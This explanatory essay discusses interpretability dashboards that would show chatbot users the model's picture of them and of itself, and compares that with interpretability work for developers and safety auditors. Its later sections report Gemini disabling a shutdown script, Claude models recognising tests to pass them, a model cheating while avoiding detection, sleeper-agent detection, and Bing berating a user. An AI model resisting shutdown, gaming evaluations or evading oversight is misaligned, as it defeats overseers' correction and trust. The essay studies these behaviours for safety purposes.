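# Showing Users a Chatbot's Model of Them and of Itself: Interpretability for Ordinary Users

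## What it means for a chatbot to have a model of its user and of itself

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Engineers choose how to train the network but not what it learns, and they cannot simply look up why it gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out by examining what happens inside the network.

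Developers use interpretability research to trace a network's mistakes to their causes and correct them. Safety teams use it to check a network for tendencies, such as deception, that may not show in its answers during testing. Ordinary users could use it to judge how much to rely on a chatbot's answer.

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed a dashboard for chatbot users, most of whom have no training in machine learning. It would sit beside the conversation and show readings of the network's internal state. They expected the most important readings to be the network's model of its user and its model of itself. Both ideas depend on an unsettled hypothesis about what neural networks learn.

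### Activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information between tokens, and a second step transforms each token's list on its own. Both steps add their results to the list, so at any point it equals the original numbers plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model from Meta, has 5,120 of them for each token at each layer.

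A chatbot's weights are numbers fixed by training, so they are the same whether the user is a schoolchild or a retired surgeon. Any representation of the particular user must be in the activations, which change with the text of the conversation.

A single activation seldom has one clear meaning. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, which are fixed combinations of many activations that rise and fall with one property. The linear representation hypothesis holds that properties correspond to such directions. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since some concepts take curved or other nonlinear forms.

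### The world-model hypothesis and its opponents

Viégas and Wattenberg started from a broader claim, which they called the world model hypothesis. They proposed that the important parts of a network's behaviour can be traced to its internal representations of things in the world that a person could recognise. These representations would arise without anyone building them in, because predicting the next word well often depends on facts that the text only implies.

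Much of the argument has relied on two cases. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose value tracked whether the review was favourable. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on transcripts of the board game Othello and recovered the position of the pieces from its activations.

The opposing view is that a language model holds only statistics about which words go together. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gave this view its best-known statement in 2021. Viégas and Wattenberg called it "certainly plausible" and did not treat the question as settled. Their proposal does not require the full hypothesis to be true, however, because a network could combine a few readable models with many memorised statistics, and the readable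 models might still be worth displaying.

Papers from 2026 still disagree about whether language models represent the world or only text. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that traditional language models learn relationships within text and not the state of the world behind it, partly because many different situations can produce the same words. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that being trained on strings doesn't limit a model to representing strings, since people learn language from sound and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested whether models distinguish properties that things have in principle, such as a tiger's stripes, from those that are only statistically common, such as a car's radio. Frequency alone should not teach a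 model this distinction. All the language models they tested were sensitive to how common a property is, but the earlier ones struggled with the distinction, while GPT-4 succeeded. GPT-4's success is only indirect evidence against the purely statistical view, because the study examined the models' answers and not their activations.

Part of the quarrel comes from the vagueness of the word "model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, replaced it with conditions that an experiment can check. In the case of the Amazon reviews, the relevant piece of the world is the reviewer's mood. The network contains a model of that mood if some *simple* function of its activations, here the value of one neuron, agrees with the judgement of a human reader. The function has to be simple because an elaborate one could work out the mood by itself from whatever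 it received, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Two more conditions exclude trivial cases:

- The same kind of simple function must fail on the raw input. If it succeeds there, the network has not had to learn anything.
- The property must not already be present in the output that the network's task demands. A network trained to label sentiment will of course represent sentiment.

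The first condition matters for chatbots because if a user types "I am twelve", finding the number twelve inside the network is unsurprising. It is more interesting to find a representation of a child when the user has only asked for help with fractions.

By these standards, the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues point out that the Othello network relies on various brittle rules of thumb as well as its representation of the board. They expect general-purpose systems to have, at most, models that operate only in some contexts.

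### The user model and the system model

Viégas and Wattenberg use *user model* to mean the network's internal representation of the person it is talking with. It may contain facts such as age, gender or country, and also something like a judgement of the person. They conjectured that such a judgement led Microsoft's Bing chatbot to tell a user in early 2023, "You have not been a good user". Their concept is broader than "theory of mind", the capacity to work out what somebody else thinks or feels, because the most useful information in a user model may be as ordinary as nationality.

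Viégas and Wattenberg's main illustration comes from Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to choose a grammatical gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT addressed one woman in the masculine while helping her choose clothes for a formal event, then switched to the feminine when she mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that a gender feature had flipped inside the network. They conceded that a large enough system built from word statistics alone would behave the same way, so the example does not prove that the network has such a feature.

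The *system model* is the network's representation of itself. The definition is deliberately loose and covers any internal feature that relates to the chatbot's large-scale behaviour, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact, what it is trying to communicate, or whether it is being helpful or deceptive. Viégas and Wattenberg avoided the more natural term "self-model" because they did not want to imply that a chatbot is conscious or self-aware in any strong sense, which it need not be to have a feature that separates fiction from journalism.

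The two models are not always easy to separate. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to say what it expects the user to want to hear, would need a representation of the user's opinions, which belongs to the user model. But whether the chatbot is trying to please belongs to the system model, because it concerns the chatbot's own behaviour. In 2023 this was conjecture, because Viégas and Wattenberg had not found specific evidence of either model in any large system.

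In interface design, "the user's model" has nearly the opposite meaning. That usage goes back to Donald Norman's chapter *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) and his book *The Design of Everyday Things*. Architecting Usability's *Communicating your mental model to the user* (2012) explains that, in Norman's terms, the designer has a design model of how the product works, the product presents a "system image" through its appearance and behaviour, and the user gradually forms a user's model of the product. Norman's term therefore refers to a person's understanding of the machine, whereas Viégas and Wattenberg's "user model" is the machine's representation of the person. Calling Norman's concept a "mental model" helps avoid confusion. A dashboard that displays the machine's user model is meant to improve the person's mental model of the machine.

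### Reading a property and changing it

Asking a chatbot what it represents is the easiest way to find out, but the answer is only more output, and asking can change the representation itself. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had language models rate their own states, such as how happy they were, and found that asking for a rating considerably shifted the internal measure of that state.

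A *linear probe* works on the activations directly. Researchers collect conversations with known labels, for example "child" and "not a child", record the activations for each, and fit a list of weights θ, one weight per activation. For a new conversation with activations x, the probe gives

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩).

Here ⟨x, θ⟩ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts this score to a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to read a real chatbot's user model.

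*Steering* uses the same geometry to change behaviour. Researchers pick a direction v, replace x with

x + N·v,

and let the remaining layers run on the altered numbers. N sets the strength of the push. The direction can be the probe's own weights θ, or the average difference between the activations of two groups of examples.

Suppose a network has only three activations, which for some conversation are x = (1, 2, 0), and a probe for "the user is a child" has weights θ = (1, −1, 0). The score is 1·1 + 2·(−1) + 0·0 = −1, and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, so the probe gives a probability of about 27 percent that the user is a child. Adding Nv, with N = 2 and v = (1, −1, 0), changes the activations to (1 + 2, 2 − 2, 0) = (3, 0, 0), which raises the score to 3 and the probability to about 95 percent.

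### Why a reading does not show use

The vector v points the same way as θ, so adding it had to raise the score, by exactly N·⟨v, θ⟩ = 4. Since the jump from 27 to 95 percent was guaranteed, we need to check whether the chatbot's answer changes to learn anything about the network.

The toy network could work in either of two ways. In the first, the later layers choose simpler words when the first activation is large, so steering that activation from 1 to 3 makes the answer more childlike. In the second, the later layers depend only on the third activation, which steering leaves at 0, so the answer doesn't change. The probe gives the same readings in both cases, and it could be accurate in both if all three activations happened to shift together whenever a child was typing. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which one part of the activations contains a world model but the output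 depends only on another part. They think this could easily happen in practice, because a linear function of thousands of numbers can pick out a great many things.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally that the worry is real. It studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model that had to answer "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. The researchers split the model's activations into thousands of component features and removed some of them. Removing features that counted heavily for both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that counted heavily only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. In repeated runs the gap between the first two groups was narrower, 10.5 against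 5.9 percent, but the order was the same. The study covers only one probe in one model, but most of the features that the probe weighted most heavily were not the ones to which the output was most sensitive, even though the probe's direction as a whole was already known to affect behaviour.

How researchers fit a probe also affects whether they can use its direction to change the model's behavior. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fit with ordinary least-squares regression, the textbook method, tend to settle on directions along which the activations hardly vary. These probes can read a property well, but pushing activations along their directions had no effect in either a toy network or Llama-2-7B. Adding a penalty on large weights fixed this, but the researchers chose the size of the penalty by its effect under intervention, so they still needed the causal test.

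A network can also use information that a probe can barely read. In a vision network that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found parts of the middle layers that influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count there. It also found parts of the final layer that had no influence on the answer even though the count was easy to read there. A probe's failure to read something is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

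Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by intervening on it. When Radford and colleagues held their sentiment neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. Another test erases the property instead of pushing it up or down. In the toy example, removing from x everything that lies along θ leaves (1.5, 1.5, 0), for which the score is 0 and the probe returns an uninformative 50 percent. If the network's answers then get worse, it was using what the researchers removed. If they don't, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues accept a successful push as evidence of causal influence, but they warn that it may work through unintended pathways and that a direction found on one task or model may fail on another.

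Whether the network uses the direction a detector measures matters less for an alarm than for a dashboard. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple linear detector for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, so it could serve as an alarm even if the network didn't use that direction. But when a dashboard shows "child: 95 percent" beside an answer, most people will assume the chatbot wrote the answer for a child, and only an intervention can show whether it did.

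## The case for showing both models to ordinary users

Even if researchers can read a chatbot's user model and system model, and can confirm by intervention that both shape its answers, showing the readings to every user needs a separate justification. Viégas and Wattenberg offered one in 2023 by comparing chatbots with older machines. Cars have fuel gauges, ovens have thermometers and coffeemakers have blinking lights, because people can use a machine more safely and reliably when they know something about its internal state. They reasoned that if a coffeemaker needs instruments, a neural network with 100 billion parameters does too.

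The argument has four premises:

1. The world model hypothesis is at least partly true, so networks contain some models that people can interpret.
2. Conversation alone does not give users all the useful information in these models.
3. A simplified reading of such a model helps a user as a speedometer helps a driver.
4. Two of the models, the user model and the system model, matter in most applications.

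Viégas and Wattenberg concluded that many future AI systems should have prominent monitors for both models, and that finding and displaying these models should be a core part of interface research. They called the argument "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies, so the claim that these monitors help people was based on analogy and a few examples.

The claim about conversation needs a defence, since a chatbot can already describe itself in words. Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that people in conversation also watch each other's faces and hands, and learn things from a smile or drumming fingers that they would not learn from the words. They added that a chatbot may hold information that it cannot or will not express. This is the stronger point, because it explains why asking the chatbot is not enough. A user who suspects a chatbot of flattering them learns little by asking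 it, because the answer may also be flattery.

### The examples

In February 2023, when Microsoft was starting to give the public access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine, a user asked it when the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing gave the release date as 16 December 2022 and insisted that this was still in the future, although it also gave the current date as 12 February 2023. Bing told the user that their phone might have a virus. It also called the user "wrong, confused, and rude" and itself "right, clear, and polite", and told them, "You have not been a good user".

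Viégas and Wattenberg proposed that a dashboard should highlight any negative judgement the chatbot makes of the user, much as a car has a warning light for low fuel, and speculated that this could help people avoid exchanges like the one with Bing. But Bing stated its judgement, so a light would have helped only if it came on earlier. It also would not have corrected Bing's original mistake about the date.

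Bing's self-praise raises a harder problem for the system model. Bing was wrong about the date, and if the network's internal picture of itself was as favourable as its words, a gauge would have repeated the error and made it seem more authoritative. A system-model display is most useful where the internal state is more accurate than the text. Viégas and Wattenberg had some reason to hope for this, since Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had found in 2022 that certain language models can sometimes judge what they know.

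The woman in the Portuguese example was Viégas herself. In *Inside the Black Box*, an article from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Weaver (2025) recounts that Viégas, a native speaker, was testing ChatGPT's Portuguese when she asked what to wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT was still using the masculine when it recommended a suit, and it agreed to a dress when she suggested one. Its advice, as well as its grammar, varied with its apparent guess about her gender. An English speaker could have received the same recommendation without the gendered adjectives that revealed the guess. To expose the guess in English, Viégas and Wattenberg suggested telling the chatbot your name and asking it to write about you in the third person.

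They extended the point to other facts about the user. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if the chatbot was giving advice suited to a teenager in Cleveland. The stakes would be higher in medicine or law, where the right answer can depend on the person's age or country. Users could state those facts in the question, but the display would help people who don't think to do so, because they would see that the chatbot had guessed wrong.

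Sycophancy makes a better case for a display, because users can't easily notice it. Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for it in 2022 on models from the AI company Anthropic. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report on a lecture by Viégas, describes one of their tests, in which a chatbot had to choose between a smaller government with fewer services and a bigger one with more. It chose the smaller government after the user introduced himself as a conservative man, and the bigger one after the user introduced herself as a liberal woman. A real user gets only one of these answers and has nothing to compare it with. Viégas thought that showing users their presumed politics would alert them that the answer was not objective. They would still have to guess how much the presumption had changed the answer.

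The main example for the system model is the difference between fact and fiction, which a network may represent because language models often train on both. Viégas told her audience she wanted "a little warning sign", like those in cars, when the chatbot switches between them.

A sign that tracked the genre of a chatbot's writing could miss factual errors, although Harvard Magazine describes such a sign as an indicator of the chatbot's "internal mode of truthfulness". If a chatbot invented a court case in a legal memo, it would still be writing in the style of a legal memo, so the sign could keep showing "factual". A user who took the sign as a measure of truth would then trust the invented case more than they would have without it.

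### What to display and how

Viégas and Wattenberg drew a mock-up in which users could choose which readings to see in a panel to the left of the conversation. An orange highlight marked a rapid change, in this case from factual information to a more fictional response. They included some provocative readings, such as the user's gender, to show the difficulties.

They expected the choice of readings to be the most important design decision, and thought only extensive experiments could settle it. Some information is useful but still undesirable to show. Gender matters for advice about clothes, but automated guesses about gender bring many problems. A programming assistant might accurately estimate a developer's skill, but showing the estimate would reassure some developers and insult others. They borrowed possible criteria from an old rule about speech: "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it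 kind?"

For the display, they recommended old-fashioned gauges, dials and lights, a style they called "steampunk". If the important readings are yes-or-no values or single numbers, designers don't need to invent new ways to show them. A panel that looks like part of a machine also reminds people that they are using one, which offsets the humanlike impression that fluent language creates.

They advised against cartoon faces for the same reason. A designer might find a feature in the network that works somewhat like an emotion and want to draw it as a smile or a frown, but they argued that any drawing of a person or an animal would suggest much more than the evidence supports. A portrait of the user would be worse, because an artist illustrating the reading "older adult", for example, would also have to choose a skin colour, a haircut and clothes, and the user could mistake all of these for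 the chatbot's opinions.

Viégas and Wattenberg found it harder to set rules for humanlike words than for humanlike pictures. Talking to a chatbot is so much like talking to a person that a strictly mechanical vocabulary could be confusing and cumbersome. Comparisons with human minds have also been productive, as when researchers found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" improved a model's performance. Critics of humanlike language warn of hype, disappointed expectations and people using the machine to evade responsibility. Viégas and Wattenberg did not settle the dispute.

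If interpretability improves, a chatbot will yield far more readings than fit on a screen. The dashboard would have to choose which ones to show based on context. Viégas and Wattenberg suggested sudden change as one signal, so a reading that usually doesn't matter could stay hidden until it jumps. Safety-related readings should always stand out, like a speed limit mark on a speedometer.

All of this requires access to the model's activations. Many chatbot products send text to a model provider and get text back through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Text is popular because developers can easily pass it on to a web page, a workplace messaging service or a voice system. Viégas and Wattenberg proposed that providers also return data on the model's internal state, either as a separate stream or as tags within the text, so that outside developers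 could display it as they saw fit. If the model is closed, outside developers depend on the provider for this data. Weaver reports that proposals at a 2025 workshop on interpretability at the Berkman Klein Center included policy incentives for companies to open their models.

### The Tesla screen and unstable readings

A Tesla's touchscreen is the closest existing example of what Viégas and Wattenberg had in mind. It shows a simplified moving picture of what the car's software has detected, including other cars, lanes, pedestrians and garbage cans. Occasionally, at a stop light, the cars on the screen flicker and jump between lanes. Viégas and Wattenberg consider this jarring but informative, because it reminds the driver that the software's picture of the road is imperfect.

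They drew the same lesson for chatbots. A network's model of its user may be incoherent or unstable, and they saw this as a reason to display it. If the display switches back and forth between "adult" and "child", the user learns that the chatbot may be confused and can correct it in a sentence.

This argument implies that the rule "Is it true?" has to apply to the gauge's report on the network, not to the network's model of the user. When a chatbot mistakes a forty-year-old for a child, the reading "child" correctly reports the network's model even though it is wrong about the user, and the user most needs to see it. If designers removed readings that were wrong about the user, they would hide the mistakes that the dashboard is supposed to reveal.

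The Tesla comparison is weaker for the system model. A Tesla driver who sees cars jumping on the display can look through the windscreen and see that they are not. Chatbot users can check most of the user model in a similar way, since they know their own age and country, but they have no independent view of whether the chatbot is trying to please them. They might notice if that gauge flickered, but they couldn't tell a steadily wrong gauge from a correct one.

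Tesla's engineers designed the car's model of the road explicitly, so they knew what each object on the screen stood for. With a chatbot, researchers must first find a representation and then decide what to call it. Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledged this difference but wrote that, as methods for reading networks improve, one can imagine a future with no practical distinction between a designed model and a learned one. This is a forecast, and they cited no study to support their observation that the display benefits Tesla drivers.

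### Earlier displays of user profiles

Showing people what a computer system assumes about them is older than chatbots. Viégas and Wattenberg mentioned Google's "Why This Ad" feature, which explains in very general terms why a person is seeing an advertisement, and the music service Pandora, which can describe the features of songs it predicts a listener will like. They called such systems a proof of concept that displaying a user model is likely to be useful. But the examples mainly show that a company can offer an explanation. Users generally see these explanations only if they ask, whereas a dashboard would show its readings continuously during the conversation.

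The essay doesn't discuss a research tradition that comes closer to a dashboard. Since the 1990s Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has worked on *scrutable* user models, which are profiles that software keeps of its users and lets them inspect and correct. In education, open learner models show students a tutoring program's estimate of what they know, and some let students challenge or edit it.

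Those systems avoid the main technical difficulty of a chatbot dashboard because their designers decided in advance what the profile would contain. An entry for "understands fractions" has a known role in choosing the next exercise, and if a student corrects it, the program uses the corrected value. Viégas and Wattenberg noted a similar difference between neural networks and Google and Pandora, whose explanations rely on features that people created. A network's user model has no entry to edit. The nearest equivalent is steering, which may change more than the direction's label suggests, or nothing.

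### The 2025 revision

An edited version of the essay, *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), appeared in April 2025 in The Bridge, the quarterly of the US National Academy of Engineering. By then the Harvard group had built TalkTuner, a working dashboard that displays an open chatbot's user model, so Viégas and Wattenberg added a discussion of feasibility. They pointed to the start-up Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce, which were developing displays of selected chatbot features with controls for users. They thought these displays gave some information about the system model but none about the user model.

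The 2025 version is more confident than the 2023 version in some places and more cautious in others. It omits the statement that the argument is tentative and untested. In 2023 the two wrote that they "would speculate" that ChatGPT has a model of the user's gender in every language, and in 2025 they wrote that it "appears to have" one. Their own group's experiments did not establish this, since TalkTuner runs on a model from Meta. The 2023 version said that information about the system model was likely to be as important to users as the user model, while the 2025 version says that it "may be helpful". The closing claim that both models will be "universally important" became "generally important". Both versions describe the question of which internal states would help users, and when, as "wide open".

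The revision drops the passages on cartoon faces, data for outside developers and unstable models, and gives more attention to control. Viégas and Wattenberg compared dashboards with the artificial horizon and the altimeter, which they credit with greatly improving the safety and control of aircraft in the early twentieth century. They suggested that dashboards with controls may be especially important for keeping vulnerable users, such as children, safe. They didn't say who would operate the controls. If a child can change a reading of "adult" to "child", they can also do the reverse. A parent or the provider would therefore probably need to lock a safety setting, and the person in the conversation could then no longer use it.

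They also connected dashboards with regulation. Cars have speedometers and roads have speed limits, and if AI systems had dashboards, society could discuss which readings were acceptable. They argued that it is hard to agree on standards without showing users what goes on inside. But a speed limit works only if 30 miles an hour means the same thing in every car. Researchers fit each probe to one network's activations, so a sycophancy reading of 0.8 may not mean the same thing on two chatbots. Regulators would need a common scale before they could set a limit, and they might get one sooner by giving chatbots the same test and scoring their answers than by reading their activations.

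The 2025 version adds a reason for concentrating on these two models: "you can't have an interface without a system and a user". If both models are present in every chatbot, researchers have a reason to study them first, because one solution could serve many products. But that doesn't make them the most useful things to show in any one product. Every car has a driver, yet car dashboards mostly report on speed, fuel and the engine. Viégas and Wattenberg accepted that other models might matter in specialised systems. A programmer may want to know which programming language and style the system is working with, and a musician may want to see which genres it is drawing on.

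### How far the instrument analogy holds

Anyone can check a speedometer by timing the car over a measured mile, but a reading of "child: 80 percent" has no such external standard. Although the user knows her own age, the gauge is supposed to measure the network's representation of her age, which may be mistaken.

In a public lecture, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) proposed that gauges for a chatbot should measure features that shape its behaviour. Researchers can check whether such a gauge is labelled correctly by changing the feature and seeing whether the chatbot's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

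The test can show that a direction affects the answers without showing that its label is the best name for it. A direction labelled "child" might stand for simple vocabulary or for homework. According to Weaver, participants in the Berkman Klein workshop similarly noted that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that simple interfaces can obscure a complex system.

Drivers also know how to respond to a speedometer reading, because they have learned that higher speeds mean longer stopping distances and they can see the limit on road signs. Some of the proposed chatbot readings would be as easy to act on. For example, a user could correct a wrong age. But if a gauge showed that a chatbot judged its user negatively, the user could apologise, rephrase the question or start a new conversation, and the speedometer analogy doesn't show which would help.

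Harvard Magazine reports that in a 2023 lecture, Viégas recalled seeing early steam locomotives at the National Railway Museum in York. They had controls for moving and stopping but no gauges for things like water consumption, and she blamed this lack for fatal explosions. She credited later safety improvements to dynamometer cars, railway carriages with equipment for measuring a locomotive's performance.

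Unlike a gauge in the driver's cab, a dynamometer car produced readings for specialists. In their 2024 lecture, Viégas and Wattenberg called it a "laboratory on wheels" and showed a photograph of the staff of one attached to the Flying Scotsman in 1931. Altimeters and artificial horizons are for trained pilots, and even speedometers are for licensed drivers. Among the machines in the comparison, only household appliances such as ovens and coffeemakers have displays for people without training, and those displays show little more than heat or whether the machine is on.

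Viégas's answer, from the 2023 lecture, is that most people don't understand how cars, washing machines or toasters work, but can use them safely because of dashboards and control panels. This is largely true of cars. But a toaster is safe mainly because its manufacturer insulated the wiring and fitted a switch that turns off the heat, and its owner doesn't have to read anything about either.

Viégas made the choice of audience explicit in *AI Dashboard Design*, a December 2024 workshop talk. Her abstract describes making neural networks safer and more effective as a primary goal of interpretability, and claims that researchers can achieve it only if their work is accessible to lay users as well as experts. The analogy with machines gives some support to the idea that displays help the people who operate them. It doesn't support the claim that lay users must have access too, since on Viégas's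 own account the railways became safer through instruments that passengers never used.

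## The case for serving developers and safety teams first

Many interpretability researchers think their work should first serve the people who build and test AI systems. They argue that a reading is most useful to someone who can act on it, and that specialists need to look for the most dangerous failures before the public uses a system.

Developers can correct a chatbot's wrong guess for every user by retraining the network, fixing its training data, or rewriting the system prompt (the instructions the chatbot receives before the user's first message). A user who notices the wrong guess can correct it only for one conversation.

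### How Anthropic traced a fault to its training data

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts entirely in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers found the cause using an activation decoder, a language model that puts another model's activations into words. Training rewards descriptions that let a second model rebuild the activations from the text alone.

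The researchers looked at a conversation in which an English message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The decoder's descriptions suggested that the network had represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The word "vodka" probably wasn't the cause, because references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the reply was still in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

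They then examined five conversations that each switched into a different language. They searched the descriptions for language names and found that the network consistently represented the language of its reply well before it began writing in that language.

This pointed to the training data. If some examples paired an English prompt with a reply in another language, a network could learn to guess a user's "real" language from slight clues in the English. The researchers found such examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they formed the hypothesis from the readings before they found the data. Only the developer can repair or remove the faulty examples and train the model again.

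The mistaken guess was part of the chatbot's model of the user, so a dashboard might have displayed it. But someone who writes in English and gets an answer in Russian already knows something is wrong and can ask for English. The user could not have found the training data. A dashboard would be more useful if the same guess had a less obvious effect. For example, a chatbot that takes someone for a non-native speaker might simplify its English, and neither the user nor the developer would have a strange reply to investigate.

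It is hard to know how much the internal readings were needed. Developers could have found the mismatched pairs by running a language detector over the training data, without looking at any activations. The readings helped developers decide where to look.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement by the company's interpretability team, describes a fault that the team fixed without an activation decoder or any other internal readings. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and saw that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown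 took absolute priority, the model always complied. Again, the fix was made by people who controlled the prompt.

### Finding dangerous behaviour before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the safety argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that training can give a network a tendency to deceive that nobody intended, and that testers can't rely on its outward behaviour to reveal this because deception is what they are looking for. He compared it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is "very obviously unreliable".

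Amodei therefore wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems. These include tendencies to lie or seek power, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix any problems and scan it again, much as doctors use MRIs to diagnose a disease and monitor its treatment. In 2025 he was willing to bet that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

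The scan is useful only if it stays independent of training. If developers train a network to produce good scans, it may learn to do so while keeping the fault. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training to measure performance accurately. He warns against training on interpretability results, and even against checking them too often during a single training run.

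A public dashboard could weaken this independence. If users gave lower ratings to answers that set off a deception light, and the company trained on those ratings, training would reward the network for keeping the light off.

Amodei addresses his requests to companies, researchers and governments. Ordinary users would benefit from the scan, but he does not propose that they read it. He comes closest when he mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires decisions to be explainable.

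Rare failures are another reason to rely on specialists. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous once in a million conversations. Someone who has ten conversations a day would see it about once every 270 years. A company can run a million tests and design them to make the failure more likely. Among millions of users, somebody would encounter the failure fairly soon, but they would have to recognise and report it, and by then it would already have happened to a member of the public.

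### Models that recognise tests

Specialists face their own problem because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The main example in DeepMind's statement comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions) unexpectedly fell to 0 percent on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

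Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 percent. But steering can have side effects, and Google DeepMind's researchers say it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test rather than from a side effect.

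Anthropic later used its activation decoder to look for the same awareness in newer models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises what the readings contributed to the alignment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. One test checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but the decoder's descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16 percent of the time. They showed such signs on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations with users who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

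The auditors learned from these readings that good behaviour in a test was weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than Claude's written reasoning had suggested. When they examined a case in which Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the decoder's descriptions referred to ways of avoiding detection. A gauge of whether the model thinks it is being tested would be valuable to these auditors but of little use to someone asking for a recipe.

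Nobody can check the percentages directly, because there is no independent record of what a network suspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the readings changed as expected. When they rewrote tests to look more realistic, the decoder found fewer signs of suspicion.

### Why audits need specialists

Anthropic also measured whether the decoder helps an auditor find a hidden motive. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the decoder, but in less than 3 percent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The auditors were AI agents, so the specialists who use interpretability tools will not always be people.

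Decoders can also invent details. One decoder's description of a text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation, but the phrase was not in the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions, and try to confirm a finding by another method before they fully trust it. Few users could do this during a conversation. Running the decoder on all of a long transcript is also impractical, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

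Even so, some of what these tools find would interest users. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, 2025) describes a decoder built for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the model refused a harmful request, it typically said it was protecting the user's safety. The decoder attributed the refusals to legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active in the network. These readings alone cannot prove that liability caused the refusals. If it did, a developer could correct the model's explanations, but the users it refused would also have a reason to know.

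### What researchers say interpretability is for

DeepMind's team states its purpose as "Trying to directly solve problems on the critical path to AGI going well". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The team previously tried to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and was disappointed with the progress. It now wants each project to have a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, and a "proxy task", which measures progress towards that goal on today's models. For example, researchers who want to detect deception in future systems might start by trying to catch current models lying about faked software tests. In the statement's main examples, researchers and auditors use the results.

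Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that he wanted interpretability to investigate worrying behaviour in real models and "tell us, should we be concerned or not".

The team puts safety work first because its main priority is AGI, but it says that it would follow roughly the same approach if it had different goals. The approach therefore does not favour developers over users, and someone with a different priority could use it to study dashboards. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, and tracked how accurately these features reproduced the original activations. It later concluded that it had learned far more from trying to use the features for specific tasks. By the same standard, a dashboard's designers should care less about the accuracy of its probes than about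 whether the display helps users do something better, such as predict when the chatbot will be wrong.

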